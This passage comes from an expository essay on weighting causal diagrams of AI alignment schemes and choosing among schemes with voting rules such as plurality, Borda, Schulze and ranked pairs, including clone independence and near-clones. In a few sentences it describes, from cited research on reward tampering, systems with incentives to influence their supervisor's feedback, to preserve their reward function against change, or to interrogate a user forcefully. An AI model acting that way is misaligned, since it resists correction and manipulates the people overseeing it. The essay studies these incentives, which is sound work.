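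Lowering the value of an arrow can also make real rivals share a vote. H2 and H2′ have the same verdicts, but each has two arrows that the other lacks. At 0.5 per arrow they are 2 apart and keep separate votes. At 0.1 they are 0.4 apart and share a vote at four fifths of the thresholds, although they describe different ways of influencing a supervisor. With this upper limit, no single value per arrow makes the versions of H1 count as copies while keeping H2 and H2′ apart.

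### How much can extra copies gain?

A modeller who favours R might keep drawing new versions of H1. With k versions at mutual distance δ, where δ is at most 2, H1's share is

(δ/2) × k/(k + 2) + (1 − δ/2) × 1/3.

As k grows, this approaches (1 + δ)/3. For δ = 0.2 the limit is 0.40, so R cannot beat C however many versions there are. For δ = 1 the limit is 2/3, and a fifth version is enough to give R a majority. Copying can win the vote for R only if the versions are more than 0.5 apart.

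Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound that also does not depend on the number of copies. Suppose there are n diagrams before the copying, and every copy lies within a distance ρ of the original. For the method above, the original and its copies together get at most

W + 2vn²ρ,

where W is the weight that all diagrams closer than α to the original, including the original itself, had before the copying. The number v is the highest probability density of r, which is ½ in the running example. With three diagrams at the start, the bound is 1/3 + 9ρ. For ρ = 0.2 this is about 2.13, which tells us nothing because no share can exceed 1. The bound becomes useful only when ρ is below about 0.07. The direct calculation is much more informative when there are only a few diagrams.

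The simplest version of the method also fails to discount the chain of A, B and C. Suppose A and C are each 1 away from B and 2 away from each other, and D is far from all three. At thresholds between 1 and 2, B is linked to A and C, but A and C are not linked to each other. No two diagrams have the same links, so each stays in its own class and gets ¼. Adding B therefore lowers D's weight from ⅓ to ¼, a drop that the method based on balls avoided. Berriaud and colleagues also describe a version that spreads each diagram's weight over its neighbours, but this moves weight only between linked diagrams, so A, B and C would still hold three quarters of the vote.

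Any method based on distance also discounts real agreement. Berriaud and colleagues simulated a news feed of 26 posts, including six similar posts from independent users. An attacker then added 20 variants of another post. With equal weights, the attacker's posts got nearly half of the feed. The new weights reduced this to about the share of a few independent posts, but they also reduced the weight of the six independent users' posts. The method would also discount experts who independently arrive at H1, so their agreement has to count through the probability of H1 instead.

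### Related models in climate science

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they combine projections. Research centres borrow code from one another, and some contribute several versions of the same model, so ten models that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent models would. The common practice is "model democracy", which treats all models as equally plausible. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that it persists despite growing evidence that equal weighting is not the best choice, citing 2017 work by Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues.

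Knutti's group proposed weights that combine a model's performance with its independence. The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)),

where the sum covers all the other models. Dᵢ measures how far the model is from observations, and Sᵢⱼ how far it is from model j. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how quickly a model loses weight for poor performance and how close two models must be to count as related. If a model has three exact copies, the denominator is 4 and each of the four gets a quarter of the weight it would have alone.

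We can apply the denominator to the diagrams by setting σ_S to 1 and leaving out performance. At mutual distance 1, each version of H1 has a denominator of 1 + 3e⁻¹ ≈ 2.10, since H2 and H3 are too far away to matter. H1's total share is about 0.49, and C narrowly beats R where the threshold method gave a tie. At distance 0.2, the share is 0.34. The two methods agree well, but a small difference between them can change the result of a close vote.

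The performance part is harder to transfer because, like stacking, it needs observed outcomes. Even with observations, the choice of measure matters. *ClimateBench v2.0* describes 2008 research in which the ranking of climate models varied considerably between variables, which is a reason to distrust any single score.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as similar. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes several existing schemes for models in CMIP, an international project that compares climate models. One uses only a model's errors in simulating the past. Another also considers how similar the models' historical simulations are. A third considers the similarity of their projections as well, so that models that project similar futures do not dominate.

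The third scheme resembles discounting diagrams for ranking alignment schemes similarly, and the same objection applies. Two models may project the same warming because they share code or because both are right, and discounting them for agreeing penalises both cases equally. For causal diagrams, it is safer to measure similarity by their assumptions, such as their arrows, and to leave out the final rankings.

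### Discounting the same diagrams twice

A redundancy weight can do harm if the modeller has already divided each hypothesis's probability among its diagrams. Suppose H1 has a probability of 0.60, H2 0.25 and H3 0.15. R should win because it has a majority of the weight. If H1 has four almost identical diagrams, each gets 0.15.

The modeller notices that the four diagrams are very similar and multiplies each one's weight by a quarter. H1's total drops to 0.15, while H2 and H3 keep 0.25 and 0.15. After rescaling, H1 has about 27 per cent of the vote, H2 45 per cent and H3 27 per cent. C now wins, although the modeller still believes H1 is more likely than the other two together.

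The error grows with the number of drawings. With k near-identical diagrams, the second discount divides the hypothesis's total by k before rescaling. Drawing many versions of H1 originally gave H1 too much weight, but now gives it too little. This penalises the hypotheses that researchers have studied most closely, since those are likely to have the most diagrams. A supporter of C could exploit this by drawing more versions of H1.

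Distance-based weights are safe to use in two ways. If nobody has assigned probabilities yet, the modeller can start from the weights instead of equal votes, much like a dilution prior, and then update them on evidence. If the hypotheses already have probabilities, the weights should only divide each hypothesis's probability among its own diagrams. This division matters when a hypothesis's diagrams rank the schemes differently.

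The second approach also works for a chain such as A, B and C. The modeller can treat the chain as one group, estimate the probability that some diagram in it is right, and divide that probability among the diagrams according to the distances between them. The group's total then no longer depends on where one diagram ends and the next begins.

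## Clone schemes under plurality, Borda, Schulze and ranked pairs

Assigning the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to H1, H2 and H3 stops duplicate diagrams from affecting the vote, but the list of schemes can contain duplicates too. In reward modelling (R), for example, the supervisor can give feedback as ratings, demonstrations or comparisons. One author may list these as a single scheme and another as three. The path test does not determine which list is correct, because all three versions have the same path from the system's behaviour through the feedback to the reward.

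Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, describe a similar problem. A robot has to cross a shallow stream and can either put on rain boots and wade or walk to a bridge. Several algorithms vote on the plans, each using its own criterion, such as the time needed or the risk of getting wet. If someone lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans, wading appears on the ballot twice. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer think such duplicates matter more here than in politics, where there may be nobody able and willing to copy a popular candidate's platform.

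### Tideman's definition

Tideman calls candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. His independence requirement has two parts: removing a clone must not change whether the winner comes from the clone set, and it must not change which outsider wins. Without the second part, the requirement would allow the removal of one version of R to change the winner from C to O.

The definition depends only on rankings, so clones need not be similar proposals. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify the name by picturing candidates as positions in space. If all voters see two candidates in the same place, nobody will rank a third between them. They concede that candidates in different places can also be clones, if no voter happens to rank another candidate between them.

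Such accidents are more likely when there are few voters. In a random ranking of three schemes, two given schemes are neighbours with probability 2/3. They would be neighbours in all of three independent random rankings about 30 per cent of the time, and in all of twenty about 0.03 per cent of the time. C and O are accidental clones in the original rankings, although they are quite different proposals.

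### Plurality splits the vote

With the current weights, R wins under plurality with 0.40 of the first places, against 0.35 for C and 0.25 for O. Suppose someone adds R′, which learns from demonstrations while R learns from ratings. Every hypothesis ranks the two next to each other, but H1's weight is split equally between rankings with R first and rankings with R′ first. R and R′ then have 0.20 each, and C wins with 0.35. Plurality is therefore not independent of clones, because adding a clone of R changes the winner from R to C.

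C may well be the better choice, since it beats R head-to-head, but it wins under plurality only because R and R′ split the same supporters. Someone who favours C could add R′ to cause that split. Tideman recalls doing this at age 12, when he ran against Michelle for class treasurer. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

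### Borda rewards numbers

Under the Borda count, adding copies can help the original scheme. Suppose someone adds copies of O, and every hypothesis ranks them directly below O. Each copy gives O one more point from every hypothesis, or 1.00 in total. C gains 0.75 per copy, because only H1 and H2 rank it above O.

| Copies added | R | C | O | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.85 | C |
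| 1 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 1.85 | C |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.85 | 2.85 | C and O tie |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 3.85 | O |

Each copy of O narrows C's lead over O by 0.25, the weight of the hypotheses that prefer O to C. R would catch up faster, by 0.40 per copy, and two copies would elect it with 2.80 points to C's 2.55. Any scheme can win this way if at least one hypothesis prefers it to each rival. Even a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 is enough if someone adds enough copies.

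The trick works best if every hypothesis ranks the copies below the original. If the hypotheses disagree, so that each version of O ranks above each other version with half of the weight, each added copy gives the other versions only half a point. With three copies, every version of O would have 2.35 points, and C would still win with 3.60. Someone who wants to help O would therefore add versions with a small but obvious defect.

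### No points system avoids the problem

Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the others. Freeman and colleagues prove that every scoring rule either allows vote-splitting or rewards copies, except for rules that give every position the same score, which always produce a tie.

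The proof first rules out any scoring rule that gives different scores to different middle positions. The remaining rules give x points for first place, y for last place and nothing in between, and they fall into two cases.

- If x + y is not zero, take a set of rankings in which every candidate comes first twice and last twice. All the candidates tie. Now replace one of them with two clones, so that each clone comes first once and last once. The clones score x + y each and the others 2(x + y), so there is no longer a tie between all of them.
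- If y = −x, with x positive, let two voters rank A first and B second, and two others rank B first and A second, with other candidates below. A and B tie. Then add a clone of A and let each of the two versions take one of A's first places. B still has two first places and now wins alone.

Eliminating candidates one at a time can stop clones from splitting the vote. The alternative vote repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the next candidate on each. When it removes a clone, those ballots go to the other clones, so the last remaining clone has all the votes that a single candidate would have had. Freeman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it is the only clone-independent rule among those that rank candidates by repeatedly eliminating the lowest scorer. However, Tideman criticises it because it can eliminate a Condorcet winner,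 and because moving up on someone's ballot can make a candidate lose.

### When there is no Condorcet winner

The Schulze method and ranked pairs always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. C is the Condorcet winner in the original rankings, and it remains the winner however many copies of R or O someone adds, because it beats each copy by the same majority as it beats the original. We need a case without a Condorcet winner to see how the two rules differ from simple majority comparison.

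Recall that the ranking of H3 changes to O > R > C if the modeller records only whether a scheme admits any unwanted incentives, not how many. The majorities then form a cycle:

- C beats O by 0.75 to 0.25.
- R beats C by 0.65 to 0.35.
- O beats R by 0.60 to 0.40.

The Borda count elects C with 1.10 points, ahead of R with 1.05 and O with 0.85. Adding one copy of R below the original would make R win with 2.05 points, against 1.45 each for C and O.

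An older method, the minimax rule, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. Here it elects R, which loses only to O, by 0.60 to 0.40. But the minimax rule can fail when three clones form a cycle. In an example by Tideman, 27 voters choose among three clones, w, x and y, and an outsider, z. Each clone beats z by 15 to 12. Among the clones, w beats x by 18 to 9, x beats y by 20 to 7, and y beats w by 16 to 11. The rule elects z, whose worst defeat is smaller than any clone's, even though z loses to every other candidate. If w leaves the ballot, x wins.

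### Schulze and the strongest path

Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, presents his rule as a slight modification of minimax. He cites simulations in which the two agree almost 99 per cent of the time. The Schulze method compares two candidates through chains of other candidates as well as directly:

1. For every ordered pair of schemes, record the weight of the hypotheses that prefer one to the other. This is the strength of the link between them.
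2. Join links into paths. A path is only as strong as its weakest link.
3. For each pair of schemes, find the strongest path in each direction. The scheme with the stronger path defeats the other.
4. Elect the scheme that no other scheme defeats.

For the cycle above, the strongest paths are:

| Pair | In one direction | In the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and C | R → C: 0.65 | C → O → R: 0.60 | R defeats C |
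| R and O | R → C → O: 0.65 | O → R: 0.60 | R defeats O |
| C and O | C → O: 0.75 | O → R → C: 0.60 | C defeats O |

R wins because its indirect claim over O, through C, is stronger than O's direct majority over R. Schulze proves that defeats decided this way can never form a cycle, so there is always at least one winner. Many organisations use the method, including the software project Debian, whose members adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16.

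R still wins if we add C′, a clone of C. No hypothesis ranks R or O between C and C′, so each link between C and R or O is as strong as the corresponding link with C′. A path from R to C that passes through C′ could go directly to C, and a path from R to O that passes through both clones could use just one of them. These shortcuts remove links without weakening the rest, so the strongest paths between R, C and O have the same strength as before.

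The same argument applies to a clone set that contains the winner. The clones all have the same paths to and from outsiders, so if C defeated every outsider before cloning, every clone of C does afterwards. At least one clone is also undefeated within the set, because defeats cannot form a cycle. In Tideman's example, all three clones defeat z, and w defeats the other two clones.

### Ranked pairs and the largest majorities

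Tideman's ranked pairs rule builds a complete ranking from the largest majorities down:

1. List all the pairwise majorities, from largest to smallest.
2. Lock in each majority in turn, unless it would close a cycle with those already locked in. In that case, skip it.
3. Elect the scheme at the top of the resulting ranking.

In the running example, the rule first locks in C over O (0.75) and then R over C (0.65). It skips the majority for O over R (0.60) because that would close the cycle, so the ranking is R > C > O and R wins again. In a cycle of three schemes with majorities of different sizes, both rules effectively ignore the smallest majority, but they can disagree with more schemes.

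Suppose H1 and H2 rank C above C′, and H3 ranks C′ above C. The rule now locks in C over O, C′ over O and C over C′, all at 0.75. It then locks in R over both versions of C at 0.65, and again skips O over R. The final ranking is R > C > C′ > O.

If ties don't interfere, the argument for any clone set is similar. An outsider has the same majority for or against each clone, so ranked pairs considers these contests together. If the majorities already locked in contradict one of them, they contradict them all, so the rule locks in all of these contests or skips all of them. A cycle among the clones affects only their order within the set. In the example with 27 voters, ranked pairs locks in x over y and w over x, skips y over w, and then places all three above z. The winner is w, as under the Schulze method.

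*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that ranked pairs and the alternative vote satisfy a stricter requirement than independence of clones. Roughly, people must be able to see from the separate rounds of the count that clones make no difference. The Schulze method fails this requirement because it has no natural rounds. This failure doesn't affect the winner, but it may matter if people have to be convinced that a list of schemes was harmless.

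### Ties between majorities

Ties are a bigger problem in a vote among hypotheses than in an ordinary election. With three hypotheses weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a majority can only be 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 or 1. Four schemes have six pairwise contests, so at least two majorities must be equal.

In Tideman's original version of ranked pairs, we try every order of the equal majorities, and every scheme that wins under some order is a joint winner. Tideman proved that this version is independent of clones if no contest is tied and the only equal majorities are those that clones make unavoidable. He suspected that it was independent in all other cases too and invited readers to find a proof or a counterexample.

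Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates: a, c, d, e, f and the clones b and b′. Ten contests have a margin of three votes, including one in which f beats a. For a to win, the rule must skip f's win over a, which it can do only if a chain of other majorities leads from a down to f.

- With both clones on the ballot, we can lock in the chain a > d > e > b′ > f. We can also lock in b over d, which makes the rule skip e over b. The candidates a, b and c are now above the rest. By a margin of one vote each, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If we consider c over a last, a wins.
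- Without b′, the chain has to run through b: a > d > e > b > f. Now b is below d and can no longer help a against c. Since c beats a by one vote, a cannot win under any order.

The tie-breaking order made it possible to place b above d and e but b′ below them, although all nine voters rank b and b′ next to each other. Zavist and Tideman prevent this by taking the order from a single voter's ranking:

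1. Choose a voter, for example at random.
2. In every tied pair, name the candidate that this voter prefers first.
3. Sort the pairs by the voter's ranking of the first candidate, and then by the voter's ranking of the second.
4. If a contest between two candidates is exactly even, treat the voter's favourite of the two as the winner.

Since the voter ranks all clones next to each other, no outsider can end up between them in the final ranking. Zavist and Tideman prove that ranked pairs with this tie-break is completely independent of clones.

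In a vote among hypotheses, we could choose H1 with a probability of 0.40, H2 with 0.35 and H3 with 0.25. This tie-break treats clones fairly, but it can elect the last choice of the hypothesis we choose. Suppose the three hypotheses in the cyclic example have equal weights, so that every majority is 2/3, and we choose H1, which ranks R > C > O. The pairs then come in the order R–C, R–O, C–O. The rule locks in R over C and O over R, and skips C over O. O wins, although H1 ranks it last. If we choose H2 or H3, the winner is again that hypothesis's last choice.

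Schulze breaks ties in his method differently, by putting majorities that the chosen voter supports ahead of those the voter opposes. If we choose H1, the majorities for R over C and C over O come before the majority for O over R, and R wins. A modeller who gets a three-way tie should probably report the tie, since any single winner depends on a lottery.

### Choosing within a clone set

Independence of clones does not require a rule to elect the best clone, which could matter if one version of R has better safeguards than another. Composition consistency is stronger and requires a rule to choose the best member of the best clone set. The result must be the same as if we replaced each clone set with a single candidate, held the vote, and then held a second vote among the members of the winning set.

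Let us return to the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and add R′ to the cyclic example:

- H1: R′ > R > C > O
- H2: C > O > R > R′
- H3: O > R > R′ > C

In a vote between only R and R′, R wins by 0.60 to 0.40. A composition-consistent rule that would elect R if R′ were absent must therefore elect R here.

The alternative vote elects R′. It first eliminates R, which has no first places, and then O. H3's weight passes to R′, which beats C by 0.65 to 0.35.

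The Schulze method produces a tie between R and R′. The direct link from R to R′ and the path R′ → C → O → R both have a strength of 0.60, and no path is stronger in either direction. The comparison between the clones therefore depends on the outsiders C and O, which composition consistency forbids. Schulze states that his method satisfies composition consistency when combined with his tie-breaking procedure.

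Ranked pairs elects R. It locks in C over O, then both versions of R over C, and skips O over R and O over R′. It also locks in R over R′, since nothing contradicts it. This works because, as Zavist and Tideman proved, clones stay together in the final ranking under their tie-break, in an order that the rule could have produced from a vote among the clones alone.

All three rules satisfy independence of clones in this example, because R or R′ wins in every case. The example shows that composition consistency is the stronger property and gives a reason to prefer ranked pairs if the list is likely to contain several versions of a method.

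A modeller could also apply the two-stage procedure by hand, using any voting rule. Tideman considered rules that search for clones first but found them unsatisfying. A small change in the votes can separate two clones, which switches the count to a different procedure and may abruptly change the winner. A single improbable hypothesis that ranked C between R and R′ would be enough to separate them.

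### What clone-independent rules give up

Independence of clones has a price. Freeman and colleagues cite a theorem by Smith and Young about rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Such a rule is a scoring rule if and only if it has two further properties:

- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters would both elect some of the same candidates, the combined group elects exactly those candidates.
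- Continuity: if we copy one group of voters often enough, its choice prevails over that of any other group.

No useful scoring rule is independent of clones, so a clone-independent rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must lack consistency or continuity. Schulze and ranked pairs both lack consistency.

Suppose the probability that developers will release the system to the public is 20/31, or about 65 per cent. If they do, the weights and rankings are those of the cyclic example with three schemes, and both rules elect R. If they do not, 6/11 of the remaining probability goes to hypotheses that rank R > O > C, and 5/11 to hypotheses that rank O > R > C. R is then the Condorcet winner, so both rules elect R again.

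But if we combine the two cases, O beats R by 17/31 to 14/31 and C by 16/31 to 15/31. O is now the Condorcet winner, and both rules elect it. We would choose R if we knew developers would release the system, and also if we knew they would not, but we choose O when we don't know.

This inconsistency is more troubling here than in politics. Voters in two merging districts can accept that a larger electorate sometimes makes a different choice. In a vote among hypotheses, the two groups are parts of one modeller's uncertainty, and it is hard to see why the modeller should abandon O after learning the answer, whatever it is. The Borda count avoids the problem because its scores add up, so if R has the highest score in both cases, it also has the highest expected score.

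Another drawback Tideman mentions is that ranked pairs will uphold one large majority even if this means overriding any number of slightly smaller ones. He thinks this is probably unavoidable for a clone-independent rule that uses only the sizes of pairwise majorities.

### Can Borda be repaired?

The Borda count may therefore be worth saving. One proposal for doing so comes from work on how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right, the subject of *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). Moral theories can vote on the available options, much as causal hypotheses vote on schemes, and the Borda count again depends on how finely someone divides the options.

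In an interview, *will macaskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill proposes to give each option a measure, the size of its share of the space of possibilities. "Drinking tea tomorrow" has a larger measure than "drinking tea with my left hand tomorrow at 3pm". A scheme's score from one hypothesis is the total measure of the schemes ranked below it minus the total measure of those ranked above it. We multiply each score by the weight of its hypothesis and add up the results.

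In the original example, where each scheme has a measure of 1, C scores 0.70, O −0.30 and R −0.40. If we add three copies of O below the original and divide O's measure equally among the four versions, each has a measure of 0.25. Together they count as much as O did alone, so C still scores 0.70. The original O gains 0.75 from the three copies below it and rises to 0.45. C still wins, whereas three copies were enough to elect O under the ordinary Borda count.

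However many copies someone adds, together they contribute less than one unit, so O's score stays below 0.70. This protects the result in this example, but not in general. In the cyclic example, C scores 0.20, R 0.10 and O −0.30. If we add one copy of R below the original and give each version half a unit, R rises to 0.60 and wins. Borda with a measure therefore limits how much a scheme can gain from copies, but it is not independent of clones, because the gain can still decide a close vote.

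The remaining gain comes entirely from comparisons within the clone set. If the hypotheses rank the copies as tied with the original, R's score stays at 0.10. The measure therefore works fully for versions that differ only in irrelevant details, such as which boot the robot puts on first. For versions with real differences, the modeller can first choose the best set by its Borda score, ignoring comparisons within each set, and then hold a separate vote among the chosen set's members.

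Both repairs require someone to decide which schemes are versions of the same proposal. Ranked pairs needs no such decision when the hypotheses rank the versions next to each other. This advantage probably outweighs its inconsistency for a long list with many authors. Borda with a measure has the stronger case when the list is short and its authors agree on what counts as a separate scheme.

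## Schemes that are almost clones

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are no longer guaranteed to protect against clone schemes if one hypothesis, however improbable, ranks a third scheme between two versions of a proposal.

Finer diagrams make this more likely. Let C\* be the variant of C that takes into account how changing its reward function would affect its later behaviour. The path test can distinguish C from C\* only if the reward function has its own node. Everitt and colleagues show in their paper on reward tampering that C\*, unlike C, may then have an incentive to preserve its reward function.

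Other schemes can then rank between the two. In direct learning, the system tries to optimise the reward function the user intends, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under the paper's assumptions, the system can have an incentive to influence the feedback only to make it more informative. This is often welcome, but it could also lead a system to interrogate its user forcefully. A modeller could therefore reasonably rank C first, direct learning second and C\* third. Everitt and colleagues give no such ranking. They think the choice between C and C\* depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

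A longer list of schemes has a similar effect. In a random ranking of m schemes, two given schemes are neighbours with probability 2/m, which is 20 per cent for ten schemes.

### Two measures

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies what happens when two candidates are close to being clones. He measures closeness in two ways:

- The deletion measure, α, is the share of voters we would have to remove to make the two candidates exact clones.
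- The swap measure, β, is the average number of swaps per voter needed to bring the two together, where each swap exchanges two neighbouring candidates.

α and β are both 0 for exact clones. They are equal when there are three candidates, because at most one other candidate can come between the two. With more candidates they can differ widely. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters rank a₁ and a₂ next to each other, but the tenth ranks a₁ first and a₂ last. One voter in ten separates the pair, so α is 0.1, but that voter puts 98 candidates between them, so β is 98/10 = 9.8.

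In a vote among hypotheses, we can use shares of the weight instead of shares of the voters. In the cyclic example, the weights are 0.40 for R > C > O, 0.35 for C > O > R and 0.25 for O > R > C. Only the last hypothesis ranks R between C and O, so α and β are both 0.25 for this pair. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect R. If C withdraws, O beats R by 0.60 to 0.40, so removing one of two near-clones changes the winner. With exact clones, this could not happen under either rule.

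### No majority rule passes the strict test

Delemazure proves that such failures persist however small α is. Under his strict test, removing either near-clone must not change which outsiders win. If one of the pair won before the removal, the one that remains must win afterwards.

Consider three candidates and 2k + 1 voters:

- k voters rank a > b > c,
- k voters rank c > b > a,
- one voter ranks a > c > b.

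Every voter ranks b and c next to each other, so they are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a and b, so α for that pair is 1/(2k + 1), which we can make as small as we like. Now suppose a rule passes the strict test and follows the majority whenever there are only two candidates. It must elect someone, but each choice leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, then b should win after a withdraws. But c beats b by k + 1 votes to k.
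- If b wins, then its clone c should win after b withdraws. But a beats c by k + 1 to k.
- If c wins, then b should win after c withdraws. But a beats b by k + 1 to k.

This rules out the Schulze method, ranked pairs, the alternative vote (instant-runoff voting) and every other rule that reduces to a majority vote between two candidates. The case k = 1 needs only three voters. The same rankings cause the same problem with unequal weights if the first two hypotheses have 0.495 each and the third has 0.01, so a hypothesis with a probability of 1 per cent can matter a great deal when the others are evenly divided.

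Delemazure concedes that the strict test may be too demanding. The one voter who separates a and b ranks a first and b last, so that voter has no reason to accept b in place of a.

### A weaker test also fails

Delemazure's weaker test requires only that we can safely remove at least one of the two near-clones. A removal is safe if the remaining near-clone wins when either of the two won before, and the same outsider wins otherwise. In the cyclic example, we can remove O because R still beats C.

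With three candidates, ranked pairs and the Schulze method always pass this test if they elect a single winner. The alternative vote does so as long as α is at most 1/3. But with four or more candidates, all three rules can fail for any α above 0. Delemazure's example for ranked pairs and Schulze has an adjustable number of voters. With 130 voters, it looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
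| 59 | d > a > b > c |
| 52 | c > a > b > d |
| 10 | b > c > a > d |
| 4 | d > c > a > b |
| 3 | c > a > d > b |
| 2 | a > b > d > c |

Only 13 voters, or 10 per cent, separate a and b. The head-to-head results are:

- a beats b by 120 to 10,
- b beats c by 71 to 59,
- c beats a by 69 to 61,
- a beats d by 67 to 63,
- d beats b by 66 to 64,
- c and d tie.

Ranked pairs locks in the first two results, skips c over a because it would close a cycle, and then locks in a over d and d over b. The winner is a. If b withdraws, c over a no longer closes a cycle, so the rule locks it in and c wins. If a withdraws, d wins because it beats b, which beats c. The Schulze method gives the same winner in all three cases.

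So a can overcome its defeat by c only if b is on the ballot, but b cannot win by itself because it loses to d. Exact clones would have identical results against c and against d. Here the contests are close, so a few voters are enough to make the results differ.

Delemazure's example for the alternative vote is similar. With both near-clones on the ballot, the rule eliminates d in the first round, and a goes on to win. If either near-clone withdraws, d survives the first round and wins.

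### When near-clones are safe

These failures can't occur if there is a Condorcet winner and the rule always elects it. At most one of the two near-clones can be the Condorcet winner, so removing the other doesn't change the result.

Delemazure extends this to cases where the top set, usually called the Smith set, has at most three members. This set is the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside it. In these cases, ranked pairs and the Schulze method pass the weaker test if no head-to-head contest is tied. If one of the near-clones is outside the top set, removing it has no effect. If both are in a top set of three, they form a cycle with the third member, which beats one of them and loses to the other. If the third member won, we can remove the near-clone that beats it. If a near-clone won, we can remove the one that loses to the third member.

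With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no contest can be tied, so the modeller only has to check the size of the top set. In the example with 130 voters, that set contains all four candidates.

Large majorities can give a stronger guarantee. If the hypotheses that separate two schemes have a total weight of α, the schemes' support against any outsider can differ by at most α. So if a Condorcet winner beats every outsider with more than ½ + α of the weight, its near-clone also beats them and would win if the winner withdrew. In the original rankings, C beats R by 0.60 to 0.40 and O by 0.75 to 0.25. If we added C\* and the hypotheses separating it from C had a total weight below 0.10, C\* would also beat R and O, and would win if C withdrew.

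Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can pass even the weaker test for some α above 0 when there are four or more candidates. He suggests studying randomised rules and requiring only that a small α has a small effect on the probabilities of winning. A simple lottery already meets this requirement. It picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its weight and elects the scheme that hypothesis ranks first. If one of two near-clones withdraws, the other takes its place under every hypothesis that ranks the two together, so the remaining schemes' combined probability of winning rises by at most α. But in the original example this lottery would elect R 40 per cent of the time, although C beats both rivals.

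### Elections, skating and deliberation

To find out how often these failures happen in practice, Delemazure examined three collections of rankings:

- **Scottish local elections.** There are 1,070 elections with 3 to 14 candidates. He kept only ballots that ranked every candidate, which left between 43 and 2,905 voters per election.
- **Figure skating.** In 48 competitions, 7 to 9 judges ranked between 14 and 30 skaters.
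- **Deliberation.** In 2,581 small groups, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions on a topic such as climate change.

None of the Scottish elections had exact clones, even though parties often fielded several candidates. In the average election, 24 per cent of voters separated the closest pair, or 45 per cent if we count only pairs from different parties. Exact clones occurred in 22 of the 48 skating competitions and in 943 (36.5 per cent) of the deliberation groups. If five voters ranked four candidates at random, exact clones would occur only 17.3 per cent of the time.

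Delemazure then removed candidates and counted how often each rule passed. The table below uses the strict test and treats two candidates as near-clones if some voters, but no more than 20 per cent, separate them. The "any loser" columns show how often the winner stays the same whichever losing candidate we remove.

| Rule | Deliberation: exact clones | Deliberation: near-clones | Deliberation: any loser | Scotland: near-clones | Scotland: any loser |
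|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Alternative vote | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Borda | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Plurality | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

(The caption of Delemazure's own table calls these figures rates of failure, but his discussion makes clear that they are rates of success.)

Ranked pairs and the alternative vote do better than Borda and plurality in every column. In the skating data, all four rules passed for every pair of near-clones, probably because most competitions had a clear winner. Delemazure did not test the Schulze method but expects it to behave much like ranked pairs.

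The weaker test was less informative. Ranked pairs passed it for 96 per cent of the near-clones in the deliberation data, but also for 97 per cent of all pairs of statements. When two statements are far from being clones, often nearly everyone dislikes one of them, and removing that one changes nothing.

*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* examines closely related Scottish data under the rule Scotland uses, which elects several candidates at once.

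The 2024 paper found at least one spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal changes who wins, in 49 of 999 elections. It also warns that people might have voted differently under another rule, a caveat that applies equally to Delemazure's comparison.

### From five people to a few diagrams

The deliberation data most resemble a vote among causal diagrams, since they have five voters and four candidates. With five voters, near-clones in the table are pairs that exactly one voter separates. Ranked pairs then fails the strict test 17 per cent of the time. It is much more stable when only losers withdraw, so most of these failures probably occur when the winner withdraws and its near-clone does not take over. A modeller who uses ranked pairs therefore has less reason to worry about deleting a redundant losing scheme than about replacing the winner with a similar one.

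The exact percentages probably do not carry over to causal hypotheses. The five people had equal votes, whereas hypotheses have unequal weights. The statements all came from the same set of opinions, and many groups ranked them almost identically, while causal hypotheses may disagree much more. Nobody wrote the statements to change the outcome of a vote, but a supporter of a scheme might propose near-copies of it for that purpose.

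The theorems carry over fully, but very small values of α may not arise. With only H1, H2 and H3, two schemes are either exact clones or separated by a weight of at least 0.25. Values such as 0.01 become possible when the modeller adds improbable hypotheses.

### Finding near-clones

Schemes that most hypotheses rank together are easy to find. Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, take every block of neighbouring candidates of a given size from each voter's ranking, then count how many voters have the same candidates in a block. This takes a few seconds for a few hundred voters and candidates. In a vote among hypotheses, we would add up the hypotheses' weights instead of counting voters.

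The modeller should search for clone sets of each size separately, because a large clone set need not contain a smaller one. In the cyclic example, R, C and O together are trivially a clone set, but no two of them are exact clones.

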